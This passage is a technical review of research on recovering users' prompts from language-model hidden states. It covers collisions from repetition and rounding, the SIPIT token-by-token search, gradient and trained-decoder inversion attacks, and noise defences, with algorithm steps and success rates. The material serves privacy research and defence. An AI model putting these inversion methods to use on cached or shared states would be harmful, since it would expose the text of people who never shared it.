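The effect also appears in Gemma 7B, a trained model. When the model was asked to count the ones in a string of ones, its last-layer states for strings that differed by a single "1" were nearly identical at around 50 digits, with a difference close to the limit of the machine's precision. The difference fell more slowly for strings of random digits ending in one or two ones. In a copying task, putting a comma after every third digit of a string of ones kept the states well apart. If two prompts with different counts share a state, the model must make the same next-token prediction for both, so it miscounts at least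 one of them.

Their tests of Gemini 1.5 are less direct. They asked the model for the last digit of a string of ones that ended in a zero, and it began to answer "one" when the string reached about 300 digits. It did better when they added a hint that the last digit was not necessarily a one. The hint may have helped the model look up the zero, or it may have made "zero" a more likely guess. Either way, the wrong answers alone don't show that the zero had disappeared from the hidden states.

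### From close states to identical ones

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Copying Under Repetition* that rounding can make such states exactly equal. Softmax divides by a sum over all positions, which a computer may calculate by adding one term at a time and rounding after each addition. In bf16, repeatedly adding 1 stops increasing the sum at 256, because 257 rounds back to 256. Once the sums in a layer stop changing, further copies of the token do not affect the layer's output.

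The proof covers models without positional encoding and models with some versions of ALiBi, which lowers attention scores in proportion to distance. It does not cover rotary embeddings. Widening the state raises the limit set by counting bits but doesn't prevent the collision, since the proof holds at any width. For a model with D layers, p-bit arithmetic and no positional encoding, the states must be identical after D × 2ᵖ repetitions, which is about 2.1 million tokens with 32 layers and 16 bits. Collisions may begin much earlier, but the theorem alone doesn't show that they occur at ordinary prompt lengths. Guo and colleagues leave open whether the argument extends to other ways of adding up the terms.

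Their experiments do show that models have trouble with repetition in practice. Qwen3.5 produced 79,984 characters when they asked it to copy 300 b's. They also trained small transformers to copy strings of up to 2,000 letters. Near that length, models using any of five standard ways of handling position, including rotary embeddings, correctly copied fewer than 26% of the strings made of one repeated letter. A two-layer model that rotated the value vectors copied all of them. Ordinary rotary embeddings leave the values unchanged, which is also why "A" and "A A" collide in a purely rotary model without a start marker. *On the Expressive Power of Floating-Point Transformers* (2026) proves that rounding restricts which functions transformers can represent on long inputs, though they can still represent a broad class on inputs of bounded length.

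### Why the collision searches did not find such pairs

Representational collapse doesn't contradict the injectivity theorem, because in exact arithmetic the difference can approach zero without reaching it.

The searches for collisions mostly did not test pairs like those of Barbero and colleagues. Von Strauss compared only prompts with the same number of tokens, and so never compared a text with a copy that had one extra token. Nikolaou and colleagues used prompts of varying length, and the closest pairs they inspected do resemble those of Barbero and colleagues. Each pair consisted of nearly identical pieces of Python code, one of which ended in extra newline tokens. One such pair lay 1.274 apart in the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, and another lay 1.146 apart in Mistral 7B. The prompts that began with different Wikipedia passages and all led to the word "dog" were at least 6.227 apart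 in Llama. The newline runs were only a few tokens long, whereas the states in Gemma 7B became nearly indistinguishable at around 50 repeated digits.

Whether two states collide also depends on how closely they must match. Nikolaou and colleagues counted two states as equal only if their entries agreed to about one part in 100,000. Neighbouring bf16 numbers differ by up to one part in 128, so states that count as distinct under this threshold can still become identical when a service stores them in bf16. Even then, the states at all positions would distinguish a text from the same text with one token added, because the longer text has one more vector.

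## Recovering the text from the hidden states at every position

Nikolaou and colleagues name three ways an attacker could obtain the hidden states at every position of a text: a leaked cache, a computation shared between several parties, or an interface that exposes a model's internal states. Their algorithm, SIPIT, can then recover the text from left to right if the attacker also has the model's weights and knows which layer the states come from.

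### A search with a three-word vocabulary

Suppose the vocabulary is "red", "blue" and "car", with embeddings 1, 2 and 4. As in the earlier toy model, the first state is the first token's embedding, and the second state is the second token's embedding plus w times the first token's. Let w be 0.5, and suppose the attacker observes the states 2 and 5.

1. At the first position, the attacker tries "red" and gets 1, which doesn't match. "Blue" gives 2, so the first token is "blue".
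2. With "blue" in place, the candidates for the second position give 2 for "red", 3 for "blue" and 5 for "car". Only "car" matches, so the prompt is "blue car".

If the attacker had wrongly chosen "red" at the first position, the candidates for the second would have given 1.5, 2.5 and 4.5. None of these equals 5, so the attacker would have detected the mistake at that point.

Causal attention lets the attacker guess one token at a time. For T tokens and a vocabulary of V, SIPIT needs at most T × V trials, while a blind search over whole texts may need V^T. In the example, these limits are 6 and 9 trials. For 20 tokens and GPT-2's vocabulary, they are about a million and 10⁹⁴.

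SIPIT would recover the wrong token only if two candidate tokens gave the same hidden state after the same prefix. "Blue red", "blue blue" and "blue car" are different prompts, and under the assumptions of the injectivity theorem, different prompts give the same state with probability zero.

SIPIT still finds the right token if noise shifts the observed state by less than half the distance between the two closest candidate states at that position. After "blue", those two states are 2 and 3, so it tolerates any shift smaller than 0.5. The distance is a separation margin over only V prompts that share a prefix, so it can be much larger than the margin over all prompts. Nikolaou and colleagues measured it in GPT-2 Small for 1,000 possible next tokens after each of 100 prompts. On average, the two closest states were 1.85 apart after the first layer and 4.64 apart after the twelfth and last layer.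 The full vocabulary is fifty times larger than this sample of tokens, so the margins over the full vocabulary may be smaller.

An attacker doesn't know the margin in advance, so Nikolaou and colleagues suggest starting with a small tolerance and raising it only if no token matches.

### Using gradients to order the candidates

In random order, finding one GPT-2 token takes about 25,000 trials on average. SIPIT finds it sooner by letting gradients suggest which token to try next:

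1. It puts a vector at the unknown position. This vector need not be the embedding of any token.
2. It computes the state that the vector produces, and the gradient of the squared distance between this state and the observed one.
3. It moves the vector in the direction that reduces the distance, ranks the tokens by how close their embeddings are to the vector, and tests the closest one it has not yet tried.
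4. If that token doesn't reproduce the observed state, it rules the token out and takes another gradient step.

The gradients affect only the order in which SIPIT tests tokens. SIPIT never tests a token twice, so it finds the right one after at most V trials, even when the gradients are misleading.

Nikolaou and colleagues tested SIPIT on GPT-2 Small with 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, 90% of them meaningful sentences and 10% random tokens. It recovered every token, taking an average of 28 seconds per prompt on one A100 chip. Trying the tokens in random order also recovered everything, but took 3,890 seconds. HardPrompts, an earlier gradient-based method for finding prompts, recovered nothing in 6,133 seconds.

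SIPIT also recovered every token of 150 longer prompts of 100 tokens each. It took an average of 146 seconds for text from GPT-2's training data, 129 for Wikipedia sentences and 107 for random tokens. It therefore doesn't rely on guessing likely text, as a decoder trained on ordinary language might. In another test with prompts of 20 to 200 tokens, the running time rose only slightly from the first layer to the last.

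For larger models, Nikolaou and colleagues used versions with 4-bit weights and 50 prompts of 10 tokens. SIPIT again recovered every prompt, in 112 seconds on average for Mistral 7B and 549 for Llama 3.1 8B. For each token, it tested about 0.2% of the vocabulary, or roughly 60 candidates for Mistral and 270 for Llama. The researchers present this as evidence that SIPIT tolerates noise. However, the setup suggests that the same 4-bit model produced both the observed and the candidate states, in which case the rounding would affect both alike and add no mismatch. A stricter test would take the observed states from the 4-bit model and compute the candidates with the full-precision one.

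### Choosing each token only once

SIPIT tests a real token after every gradient step. Słowikowski and Majewski instead keep updating the vector until it nearly reproduces the observed state or they have taken K steps. Only then do they test the C tokens whose embeddings are closest to the vector. They accept the first token that reproduces the state, and if none does, they use the closest one.

They applied this method to the last-layer states of GPT-2 Small for 10-token excerpts of web text. It recovered 66.9% of the prompts exactly with 1,000 steps (K) and 2,000 candidates (C), and 97.5% with 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates. The paper attributes the improvement to the longer list of candidates, but the extra steps probably account for around half of it. In a separate test, doubling the steps from 1,000 to 2,000 while keeping 2,000 candidates raised exact recovery to about 84%.

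A list of 10,000 candidates covers a fifth of the vocabulary. If the list covered the whole vocabulary, the final check would find the right token at every position, for the same reason that SIPIT does. The remaining failures therefore come from the limited search, not from information missing from the states.

Most of the errors were in very common tokens, such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma. Słowikowski and Majewski explain that the embeddings of such tokens lie close together, so a slightly inaccurate vector is enough to select the wrong token. The embeddings of names, technical terms and digits are farther from their neighbours. The paper suggests that a random password may therefore be easier to recover than ordinary prose.

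The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is given as counts rather than failure rates, and common tokens would top the list even if all tokens were equally likely to fail. Of the 542 wrong tokens, 417 began with a space, but GPT-2's tokens for most words in running text also begin with a space. The errors are also not independent. About a third of the 450 prompts failed, averaging three or four wrong tokens each, and many of these probably followed from an earlier mistake.

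An attacker can detect such mistakes without knowing the original text. If all the tokens so far are correct, running them through the model reproduces the observed states almost to machine precision. The mismatch jumps at the first wrong token and keeps accumulating because later states depend on that token. By the end of a prompt, the total mismatch was about ten orders of magnitude larger for incorrect reconstructions than for correct ones.

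Słowikowski and Majewski also ran SIPIT on 100 of the same kind of prompts:

| Method | Prompts recovered exactly | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|
| SIPIT | 100% | 0.65 |
| One choice per token, K = 1,000, C = 2,000 | 73% | 17.8 |
| One choice per token, K = 2,000, C = 10,000 | 96% | 30.6 |

SIPIT is faster because it stops as soon as a token matches, often long before the vector has converged. Słowikowski and Majewski present their method mainly as a way to study the search, since it shows how close the vector came to the right token and where the search went wrong. SIPIT is the better method for an attacker.

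### Deep layers of larger models

When a user's device runs the first layers of a model and a server runs the rest, the server receives hidden states instead of text. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether running more layers on the device protects the user better by making those states more abstract. Its attacks search for the embeddings at all positions at once and convert them to tokens only at the end.

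Dong and colleagues' first attack, Embedding Recovery, adjusts the embeddings directly. It works well in shallow layers, but by layer 8 the gradients reach around 10¹² and the search becomes unstable. Their second attack, Token Basis Selection, writes each embedding as a weighted combination of fixed perpendicular vectors and keeps the weights within bounds. They say the new coordinates stabilise the gradients. Rotating the coordinates can't change a gradient's length, though, so the bounds or the different starting point probably matter more.

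Both attacks were tested on Llama-2-7B-chat, which has 32 layers, with 479 prompts of at most 63 tokens. Token overlap is the F1 score between the tokens of the original and those of the reconstruction, and is 100 if they all match.

| Layer | Attack | Prompts recovered exactly | Token overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Embedding Recovery | 52.6% | 88.2 |
| 8 | Embedding Recovery | 6.1% | 87.9 |
| 8 | Token Basis Selection | 48.2% | 82.6 |
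| 16 | Token Basis Selection | 31.7% | 69.1 |
| 24 | Token Basis Selection | 27.4% | 75.3 |
| 32 | Token Basis Selection | 4.0% | 56.0 |

Recovery gets worse with depth, but this doesn't show that the deep states contain less of the text. The model computes layer 24 from layer 16, so layer 24 can't contain anything about the text that layer 16 lacks. Yet token overlap was higher at layer 24, where Dong and colleagues found that the search kept improving until about 30,000 steps, while at layer 16 it stalled after about 20,000. The choice of attack made an even bigger difference. At layer 16, Embedding Recovery reached an overlap of 7.6 on a sample of 200 prompts, compared with 69.1 for Token Basis Selection on the full set.

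Token Basis Selection also worked on much longer texts. From the middle layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it reconstructed a medical prompt of 4,112 tokens with an overlap of 86.9. Dong and colleagues recovered none of the long prompts exactly from this model, but many of the errors were near misses. In one case, the attack returned "boyfriend" where the text had "friend", and the correct token ranked third among the candidates. Running the top few candidates through the model, as SIPIT does, might have corrected such errors.

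Results varied between models in ways that depth and size don't explain. From the middle layer of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the attack exactly recovered 64% of the long prompts in one coding dataset. Dong and colleagues suspect that the bias terms in Qwen's attention make the model easier to invert, but they did not test this. With the same settings, the overlap on long mental-health prompts was 88.3 for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and 78.5 for one with 8 billion. Dong and colleagues suggest that the larger model's wider states keep more information, but an easier search on that model would explain the difference equally well.

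These attacks require the model's weights. Dong and colleagues trained a network for attackers who lack them, which reconstructs text from the hidden states at all positions. It recovered 61% of short prompts exactly from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when the prompts were similar to its training data. On a more varied set of prompts, a network of this type recovered 13%. SIPIT doesn't have this weakness because it isn't trained on example texts.

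### What a failed inversion can prove

In an earlier study, *Masked Mixers for Language Generation and Retrieval*, Badger (2024) concluded from a failed gradient search that a transformer's last hidden layer contains "not very much" information about the input.

The method starts with random embeddings at all positions. Over 500 steps, gradient descent adjusts them together to bring the resulting last-layer states closer to the observed ones. The method then uses the pseudo-inverse of the embedding matrix (a substitute for the inverse, which a non-square matrix doesn't have) to turn each final embedding into scores for the tokens, and picks the highest-scoring one. For small transformers trained on simple children's stories, most of the tokens it picked were wrong.

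Badger compared these transformers with masked mixers, a new architecture that replaces attention with weights that don't depend on the text. Instead of computing the weight between two positions from queries and keys, a masked mixer learns one weight for each pair of positions and uses it for every text. A mask sets the weights from later positions to zero. For example, the update at position three might always take 0.5 of the vector at position one and 0.2 of the vector at position two. The same gradient method recovered the input almost perfectly from untrained masked mixers, and from the larger ones after training. Badger concluded that attention loses most of the input, because concentrating on some tokens means neglecting others.

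SIPIT's results show that this conclusion doesn't follow, at least for the states at every position. The clearest comparison is with the online article *Sentence Representation with Language Models*, which applied the same joint method to GPT-2. The method could recover "The sky is blue." through one untrained layer after 1,000 or more steps, but through two untrained layers it returned "The sky is tragedies." In trained GPT-2 models it produced gibberish even from the first layer, whereas SIPIT recovers every token.

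The article's search found vectors that produced states similar to those of a real sentence, and only afterwards converted these vectors to tokens. It did not find gibberish texts with the same states as the sentence, so it does not establish the article's conclusion that GPT-2 models cannot distinguish real English sentences from gibberish. Most vectors are not the embedding of any token, so the model never receives them in normal use. Many of them can lead to nearly the same state even if every real text has its own. SIPIT avoids this problem because it accepts only real tokens and checks each one in the model.

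Dong and colleagues also searched all positions together and recovered most tokens of many prompts, so searching this way does not by itself make a method fail. Success also depends on the gradients. The article found that GPT-2's gradients were badly conditioned, meaning that progress needed carefully chosen step sizes and very many steps, and that training made the conditioning much worse. Masked mixers may therefore do well in Badger's test because their fixed weights make the search easier, rather than because their states contain more of the text, and the test can't show which explanation is right.

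### Each state has to identify only one token

SIPIT's success can be overinterpreted too. SIPIT has already recovered all the earlier tokens when it reaches a position, so the state there only has to distinguish between the possible tokens at that position. This takes at most log₂ V bits for a vocabulary of V tokens, which is 15.6 bits for GPT-2 and about 17 for Llama 3. GPT-2's last-token state would have to supply up to 312 bits to identify a whole 20-token prompt on its own.

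The token at a hidden state's own position is the easiest to identify, because its embedding feeds directly into that state, while information about earlier tokens has to arrive through attention.

Setting w to zero in the toy model removes attention, so the states for "blue car" become 2 and 4. SIPIT still recovers both words, because each state equals the embedding of its own token. But the last state is 4 for "red car", "blue car" and "car car", so it contains nothing about the first word. The states at every position can therefore allow perfect recovery even when the last state contains only the last token.

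In real transformers, attention makes later states depend on earlier tokens. Słowikowski and Majewski saw a mismatch accumulate after a wrong token, which is direct evidence of this dependence. It shows that an earlier token leaves some trace, but not that anyone could recover the token from the last state alone. SIPIT's position-by-position search doesn't help with that, because all the tokens are unknown at once and the number of candidates goes back to V^T.

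Badger's 2024 study also ran the gradient search on the last-token state alone. The search recovered more of the input from masked mixers than from transformers, but it was inaccurate for both on inputs of around 512 tokens. This failure is no more conclusive than the others. Badger later replaced gradient descent with a trained decoder, saying that the old method could not accurately invert single vectors.

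### Stored states as stored text

Nikolaou and colleagues call hidden states "the prompt in disguise" and argue that a system that stores or transmits them is in effect handling the user's text. If so, data-protection rules should treat the states like the prompt, including when a user asks for the text to be deleted.

An attacker who has the model's weights and accurate hidden states at every position can recover the text exactly and confirm that the result is right. This is a realistic threat because many widely used models have public weights. Caches usually store keys and values instead of hidden states. The same trial-and-error search should work on these, though the proofs for SIPIT cover only hidden states.

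Adding noise to the states before storing them can protect the text, but it also makes the states less useful. Dong and colleagues tested several kinds of noise on the middle layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model's score on a multiple-choice exam fell sharply before the noise stopped their trained network from recovering the gist of the prompts. Running the model with 8-bit or 4-bit weights offered almost no protection. Token Basis Selection was much more sensitive to noise and recovered nothing meaningful even at the weakest level they tried of one type, so a defence that stops one attack may not stop another.

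Bell trained a network to recover prompts from GPT-2's hidden states at all positions, and it recovered 94% of them exactly. After Bell added noise designed to hide the input, the network recovered none, but the noise also considerably damaged the model's predictions. In Bell's main experiments, which concern single states, none of 1,536 settings for Gaussian noise achieved both moderate privacy and moderate usefulness. Bell concludes that better noise of this kind won't solve the problem, and proposes changing the architecture so that predictions depend on only a small part of the state.

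The argument is weaker for a service that keeps only the last-token state of each text, for example to search a document collection. SIPIT can't recover a whole text from that one vector. An attacker with a list of candidate texts can still run each one through the model and look for a match, so even a single state isn't anonymous. Whether the attacker can recover a text they have never seen depends on how much of the input a decoder can extract from the state.

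## How a trained decoder measures what one hidden state holds

To find out how much of a text can be recovered from its last-token state, researchers train a second network, the decoder, to reconstruct the text from that one vector. The decoder trains on many texts paired with their states and learns how the model encodes information in those states. Its errors on new texts show how much it could not recover.

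Badger's decoder recovered about one token in twenty this way, while Zhao and colleagues' decoder recovered about half. The difference is probably due in large part to text length, since Badger's texts were 512 tokens long and Zhao's only 16. But the two studies also used different kinds of decoder and different scores, so their results would not be comparable even for texts of the same length.

### Spreading one state over 512 positions

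Badger's procedure, from the February 2026 paper on language model memory, has five steps:

1. Run a text of 512 tokens through a trained model whose layers are frozen, so that the experiment can't change them.
2. Keep the last layer's state at the final position and discard all the others.
3. Unroll this state into 512 vectors, one for each position in the text.
4. Train a decoder to predict all 512 tokens from these vectors in a single pass.
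5. Measure its errors on held-out texts, because a decoder could do well on its training texts by memorising them.

Unrolling slides a window along the state. Suppose the state has six numbers, a to f, and the window covers three. The first position gets a, b and c, the second gets b, c and d, and the sixth wraps around to get f, a and b. A seventh position would get the same window as the first, so the state needs at least as many numbers as the text has tokens, or an extra layer to widen it. One learned matrix, the same for every position, turns each window into an input for the decoder. *Know Your Limits* (Badger and Neligeorge, 2025) uses a window that covers half the state, so with a 512-number state every position gets 256 numbers.

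Giving the decoder a copy of the whole state at every position would be simpler, but transformers trained this way reconstructed texts poorly. Badger and Neligeorge suspect that the positional encoding doesn't make the copies different enough. With standard rotary embeddings, the copies stay identical through every layer, as with the prompts "A" and "A A", so the decoder has to make the same prediction at all 512 positions. Masked mixers can use copies because their mixing weights differ from position to position.

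According to Badger's web page *Language Mixers IV*, in the tests of small models Badger replaced the original token embeddings with new ones trained along with the decoder, so only the layers stayed frozen. The new embeddings can adapt to whatever the layers pass on most easily, so these tests may overstate what the model retains when it reads text through its own embeddings. For larger pretrained models, Badger froze the embeddings too.

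### Entropy ratio and token accuracy

Badger reports two scores. Token accuracy is the stricter one:

token accuracy = tokens predicted correctly in their own position / all tokens

The entropy ratio also gives credit for near misses. It compares the decoder's cross-entropy loss L, averaged over tokens, with the loss of a guess that knows nothing:

entropy ratio = 1 − L / L₀

For a small causal transformer, the decoder's loss was 6.214 and L₀ was 9.03, so the ratio is 1 − 6.214/9.03 = 0.31. A loss of 6.214 means the decoder gave the correct token a geometric mean probability of about 1 in 500. A uniform guess over the vocabulary of 8,000 tokens would give it 1 in 8,000.

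These losses are in nats, although Badger's paper refers to bits. A uniform guess over 8,000 tokens has a loss of ln 8,000 = 8.99 nats, or 12.97 bits, and only the figure in nats is close to Badger's L₀ of 9.03. L₀ is slightly higher because *Language Mixers IV* computes it by drawing a random score between 0 and 1 for every token and applying softmax, which makes the probabilities slightly unequal and raises the expected loss by about 0.04 nats. This hardly affects the ratio, which would be the same in bits if both losses were converted. But treating 6.214 as bits and comparing it with 12.97 would give 0.52 instead of 0.31.

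### What a decoder scores without the state

*Structured Recurrent Mixers for Massively Parallelized Sequence Generation* (Badger, 2026) describes the entropy ratio as the fraction of input information that the model retains. A ratio of 1 means perfect recovery, but a decoder does not get a ratio of 0 from a state that holds no information about the input.

Even if every state were a row of zeros, the decoder could still learn that "the" and the comma are common and that "zebra" is rare. Its loss would be lowest if it gave each token a probability equal to its frequency, and that loss would be the entropy of those frequencies. If that entropy were 6.5 nats, the ratio would be 1 − 6.5/9.03 = 0.28, almost as high as the causal transformer's 0.31.

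The 6.5 is hypothetical, but measurements on similar text suggest the real figure is close. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on LLM Tokenizers* (Erdogan, Gorle and colleagues, 2026) found that with a vocabulary of 16,000, tokens in English web text have a frequency entropy of about 10.5 bits, or 7.3 nats. That is 75% of the maximum for that size, so guessing by frequency alone would score about 0.25. If the share is the same for Badger's 8,000-token vocabulary, the loss without any state is about 6.76 nats.

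| Reference guess | Loss of the guess (nats) | Drop to 6.214 (nats) | Drop as share of the guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badger's uninformed guess | 9.03 | 2.82 | 31% |
| Token frequencies, estimated from Erdogan and colleagues | 6.76 | 0.54 | 8% |
| Token frequencies, hypothetical | 6.5 | 0.29 | 4% |

Most of the 0.31 probably comes from what the decoder learned about English in training. The same paper on recurrent mixers reports ratios of 0.22 for a trained Mamba model (a design with a fixed-size state) and 0.19 for an untrained one. If 0.25 is roughly the right baseline there, these decoders did worse than one that ignored the state, which would mean they had not even finished learning the token frequencies.

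Token accuracy also has a floor. "The" makes up roughly one in twenty words of ordinary English, so a decoder that output "the" at every position would get a few percent of the tokens right. Badger's accuracy of one in twenty is not far above that.

The ratio also depends on vocabulary size. Suppose the vocabulary gains 120,000 tokens that never occur in the texts. The decoder soon learns to give them almost no probability, so its loss stays at 6.214 nats, but the loss of a uniform guess rises to ln 128,000 = 11.76 nats. The ratio therefore rises from 0.31 to 0.47. Differences in size between real vocabularies have a similar effect, since most tokens in a large vocabulary are rare.

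This matters when comparing models. For a Llama model with one billion parameters and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, Badger reports a ratio of 0.419 on 512-token texts. If Badger normalised by that model's own vocabulary, the decoder's loss was about 6.8 nats, so the Llama model has both a higher ratio and a higher loss than the small transformer. The losses aren't directly comparable either, because a token from a larger vocabulary covers more text on average and is harder to predict. A fairer comparison would measure how much each state lowers the loss from that model's own no-state baseline, per character rather than per token.

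### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a quantity with such a baseline built in. It depends on a class V of permitted decoders, for example all transformers of a given size. Let H_V(text | state) be the lowest average loss that any decoder in the class can reach with the state, and H_V(text) the lowest it can reach without it. The usable information is the difference:

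I_V(state → text) = H_V(text) − H_V(text | state)

In the hypothetical case above, the usable information is 6.5 − 6.214 = 0.286 nats per token, whereas the comparison with an uninformed guess gave 2.8. If the class contains every possible decoder, the two terms become ordinary entropies and the usable information equals the mutual information.

Xu and colleagues require every class of decoders to include some that ignore the state they receive, so usable information can't be negative. It is exactly zero when the state is independent of the text. Estimating it takes two training runs, one with the real states and one in which the decoder receives the same constant vector for every text. Badger ran a similar control in a different experiment, replacing a model's memories with vectors of ones. The retention scores use an untrained model for comparison instead. This is useful, but it doesn't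 show how well a decoder does without a state, because an untrained model's state also depends on its input.

Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which determines the original message but contains practically no usable information for a reader who can't break the code. Decrypting it makes the information usable, even though no computation on the encrypted message can add mutual information with the original. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same point about neural networks, where a representation that encodes something in a highly nonlinear way can have high total information but little usable information.

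As with mutual information, a decoder's result is only a lower bound. Any improvement on the best decoder without a state must come from the state, but another decoder, in the same class or a larger one, may extract more from it. Xu and colleagues prove that enlarging the class never raises the lowest possible loss. The bound also depends on the decoder without the state being well trained. Otherwise, its loss is too high, and part of the measured improvement doesn't come from the state.

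Another method starts from the share of tokens recovered. *Rethinking the Understanding Ability across LLMs through Mutual Information* (2025) uses Fano's inequality to turn this share into a lower bound on mutual information. If a decoder gets a fraction e of the tokens wrong, the remaining uncertainty per token is at most

h(e) + e log₂(V − 1)

where V is here the vocabulary size and h(e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability e. For 5% accuracy and 8,000 tokens this comes to 12.6 bits. If all tokens were equally likely, they would start with 12.97 bits of uncertainty, and the state would have to supply at least 0.36 bits per token. With realistic frequencies they start with about 9.7 bits. That is already less than 12.6, so the inequality then guarantees nothing. The choice of baseline decides the result here too.

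### A test on states with known content

Testing a newly trained decoder on states whose content is known shows how much it misses. An autoencoder provides such states. Its encoder compresses a text into one vector, and its decoder, trained together with the encoder, rebuilds the text from that vector. Whatever the original decoder recovers must be in the vector. Badger froze the encoders of two autoencoders, discarded their decoders, and trained new decoders by the same procedure as for the causal models.

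| Autoencoder | Token accuracy, original decoder | Token accuracy, new decoder | Loss, original decoder | Loss, new decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked mixer | 92% | 77% | 0.435 | 1.528 |
| Transformer | 43.3% | 33.5% | 2.924 | 2.935 |

The losses come from *Language Mixers IV* and appear to be for the same models. The transformer's accuracy fell by ten points while its loss barely changed. Either accuracy and loss can diverge this much, or the figures come from different runs.

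The new decoders missed between a sixth and a quarter of the tokens that the original ones recovered. Since the original decoders recovered these tokens from the same kind of vector, the shortfall comes from the new training run. Part of it may have arisen because the new run also had to relearn the token embeddings.

*Language Mixers IV* argues from this control that training the decoder longer could not change the conclusion about causal models, because their scores are so far below those of the autoencoders. The control does make it unlikely that the procedure fails in general. But the decoder may miss much more of what a causal model's last state holds than it misses in an autoencoder's, so the causal model's score should not be corrected as if the two shares were equal. An autoencoder's states are easy to decode because training adjusted them until a decoder could recover the text from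 them. Next-token training does not push the last state toward a form that allows a decoder to recover the whole text. Testing whether the decoder misses more in such states would require states with known content that were not trained with a decoder.

### Rep2Text: a language model as the decoder

Zhao and colleagues start from a decoder that already knows how to write. Their method, Rep2Text, first appeared in November 2025 and borrows its design from systems that let language models describe images. Those systems translate an image into vectors that a language model can read as if they were words. Rep2Text does the same with a hidden state:

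1. A target model, such as Mistral 7B, reads a 16-token passage, and the method takes the last-token state from one of its layers.
2. A small network, the adapter, turns this state into 16 vectors of the same size as the decoding model's token embeddings. Each is the sum of the state itself, resized if necessary, and a learned component specific to that vector.
3. A second language model, such as Llama-3.1-8B, receives these vectors followed by a written instruction, and writes out the passage one token at a time.

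In the main experiments, only the adapter is trained, on 640,000 Wikipedia passages. Training takes about seven hours on two A100 chips, and the test uses 1,000 held-out passages. Fine-tuning the decoding model as well raised the share of recovered words by only 0.03. The number of vectors mattered more. Results improved as it rose to 16, the length of the passage, but got worse at 32.

The scores are more lenient than Badger's. ROUGE-1 measures the overlap in single words, regardless of order. It averages the share of the original that appears in the reconstruction and the share of the reconstruction that appears in the original. ROUGE-2 does this for pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L for the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts. If the original is "dog bites man" and the reconstruction is "man bites dog", ROUGE-1 is 1, ROUGE-2 is 0 and ROUGE-L is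 one third. Token accuracy is also one third, because only "bites" is in its place. If a decoder recovers a text perfectly but inserts an extra word at the start, ROUGE-1 stays high while token accuracy drops to almost zero.

Other scores measure meaning. BERTScore compares the words of the two texts using vectors from another language model, so a synonym gets partial credit. GPT-4.1-mini also rated from 0 to 5 how well each reconstruction kept the sentence structure, the named entities and the topic. To check these ratings, five volunteers rated 200 of the passages. GPT-4.1-mini gave lower scores than the volunteers for structure and slightly higher scores for entities and topic.

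### How a decoder uses its own knowledge of language

A decoder that generates text word by word can use the earlier words to predict the next one. Suppose every text is either "New York" or "Los Angeles", with equal probability, and the hidden state holds no information about which. Badger's decoder, which predicts all positions at once, has to guess both words, so it has a loss of 1 bit on each and may produce "New Angeles". A word-by-word decoder has a loss of 1 bit on the first word and 0 on the second, because the first word determines the second.

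This advantage is large in real text. Badger and Neligeorge report a loss of about 2.6 nats per token for a causal model that predicts web text with the 8,000-token vocabulary. A decoder that generated text word by word, given the correct earlier words but no hidden state, could do about as well. Its entropy ratio would then be 0.71, more than twice the 0.31 that Badger's decoder reached with the state. Rep2Text is given the correct earlier words at every step during training but only its own earlier words in the test, so an early mistake can cause more errors later in the passage.

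With a no-state baseline, the word-by-word decoder gives the better measurement. Suppose the state reveals which city the text names, which is 1 bit of information. The loss of the word-by-word decoder drops from 1 bit to 0, but the loss of the decoder that predicts both words at once drops from 2 bits to 0, because it counts the same bit twice. This overcount could be larger in longer texts, where many words follow from a few others.

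Zhao and colleagues ran an experiment close to a no-state baseline. They trained one adapter on states from Mistral 7B paired with unrelated passages, so the states could not help, and compared it with one trained on the correct pairs. In a third version, the pairs were correct, but the decoder had to write the passage's words in reverse order.

| Training pairs | ROUGE-L | Token overlap (F1) | BERTScore |
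|---|---|---|---|
| Correct passage | 0.474 | 0.477 | 0.782 |
| Correct passage, words reversed | 0.410 | 0.423 | 0.738 |
| Unrelated passage | 0.076 | 0.091 | 0.396 |

With unrelated pairs, the decoder recovered almost nothing, so fluent guessing alone can't explain the main result. The last row also gives a baseline for each score. Two unrelated texts still get a BERTScore of about 0.4, so 0.78 is less impressive than it looks. The reversed passages are also strong evidence against guessing alone, because learned language patterns help much less in writing a sentence backwards, yet the scores fell only slightly.

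The training loss was 1.329 with correct pairs and 3.078 with unrelated ones. The difference of 1.75 nats per token, or about 40 bits for a 16-token passage, is the closest thing to an estimate of usable information in either study. The estimate is rough because both losses were measured on training data, which the adapter saw four times, and because the training method blurs the target probabilities by design.

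Even correct pairs don't show that the state contains each recovered word separately. If the state encodes only that the passage introduces an American actor, a decoder trained on Wikipedia can supply "(born", "is an American actor" and much of the punctuation. It is legitimate to count these words as recovered when measuring what an attacker could reconstruct, but misleading when measuring how many words the state stores, since a few bits about the topic may account for many of them.

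Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, found a related problem with methods that use one language model to answer questions about another's hidden states. The questions asked for facts such as the currency of a country mentioned in the text. A version of Llama 3 trained to read hidden states answered 64% correctly on average, the same as the ordinary model given only the text. When the model reading the states had learned facts that the other model hadn't, its answers often reflected those facts. Likewise, a reconstructed passage can contain a plausible birth year that was never in the state, and a reader can find the mistake only by comparing the passage with the original.

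If the recovered text came mostly from the decoder's general knowledge, larger decoders should recover more. Zhao and colleagues gave the same Mistral states to five decoders with 3 to 72 billion parameters. ROUGE-1 was 0.52 for the smallest, 0.51 for the largest, and between 0.47 and 0.52 for the others. The decoders came from two families, Llama and Qwen, so they differed in more than size. Li and colleagues tested whether decoders could reconstruct inputs from a single state well enough to answer questions about them, and the much smaller T5-Base did better than Llama 3 in most categories.

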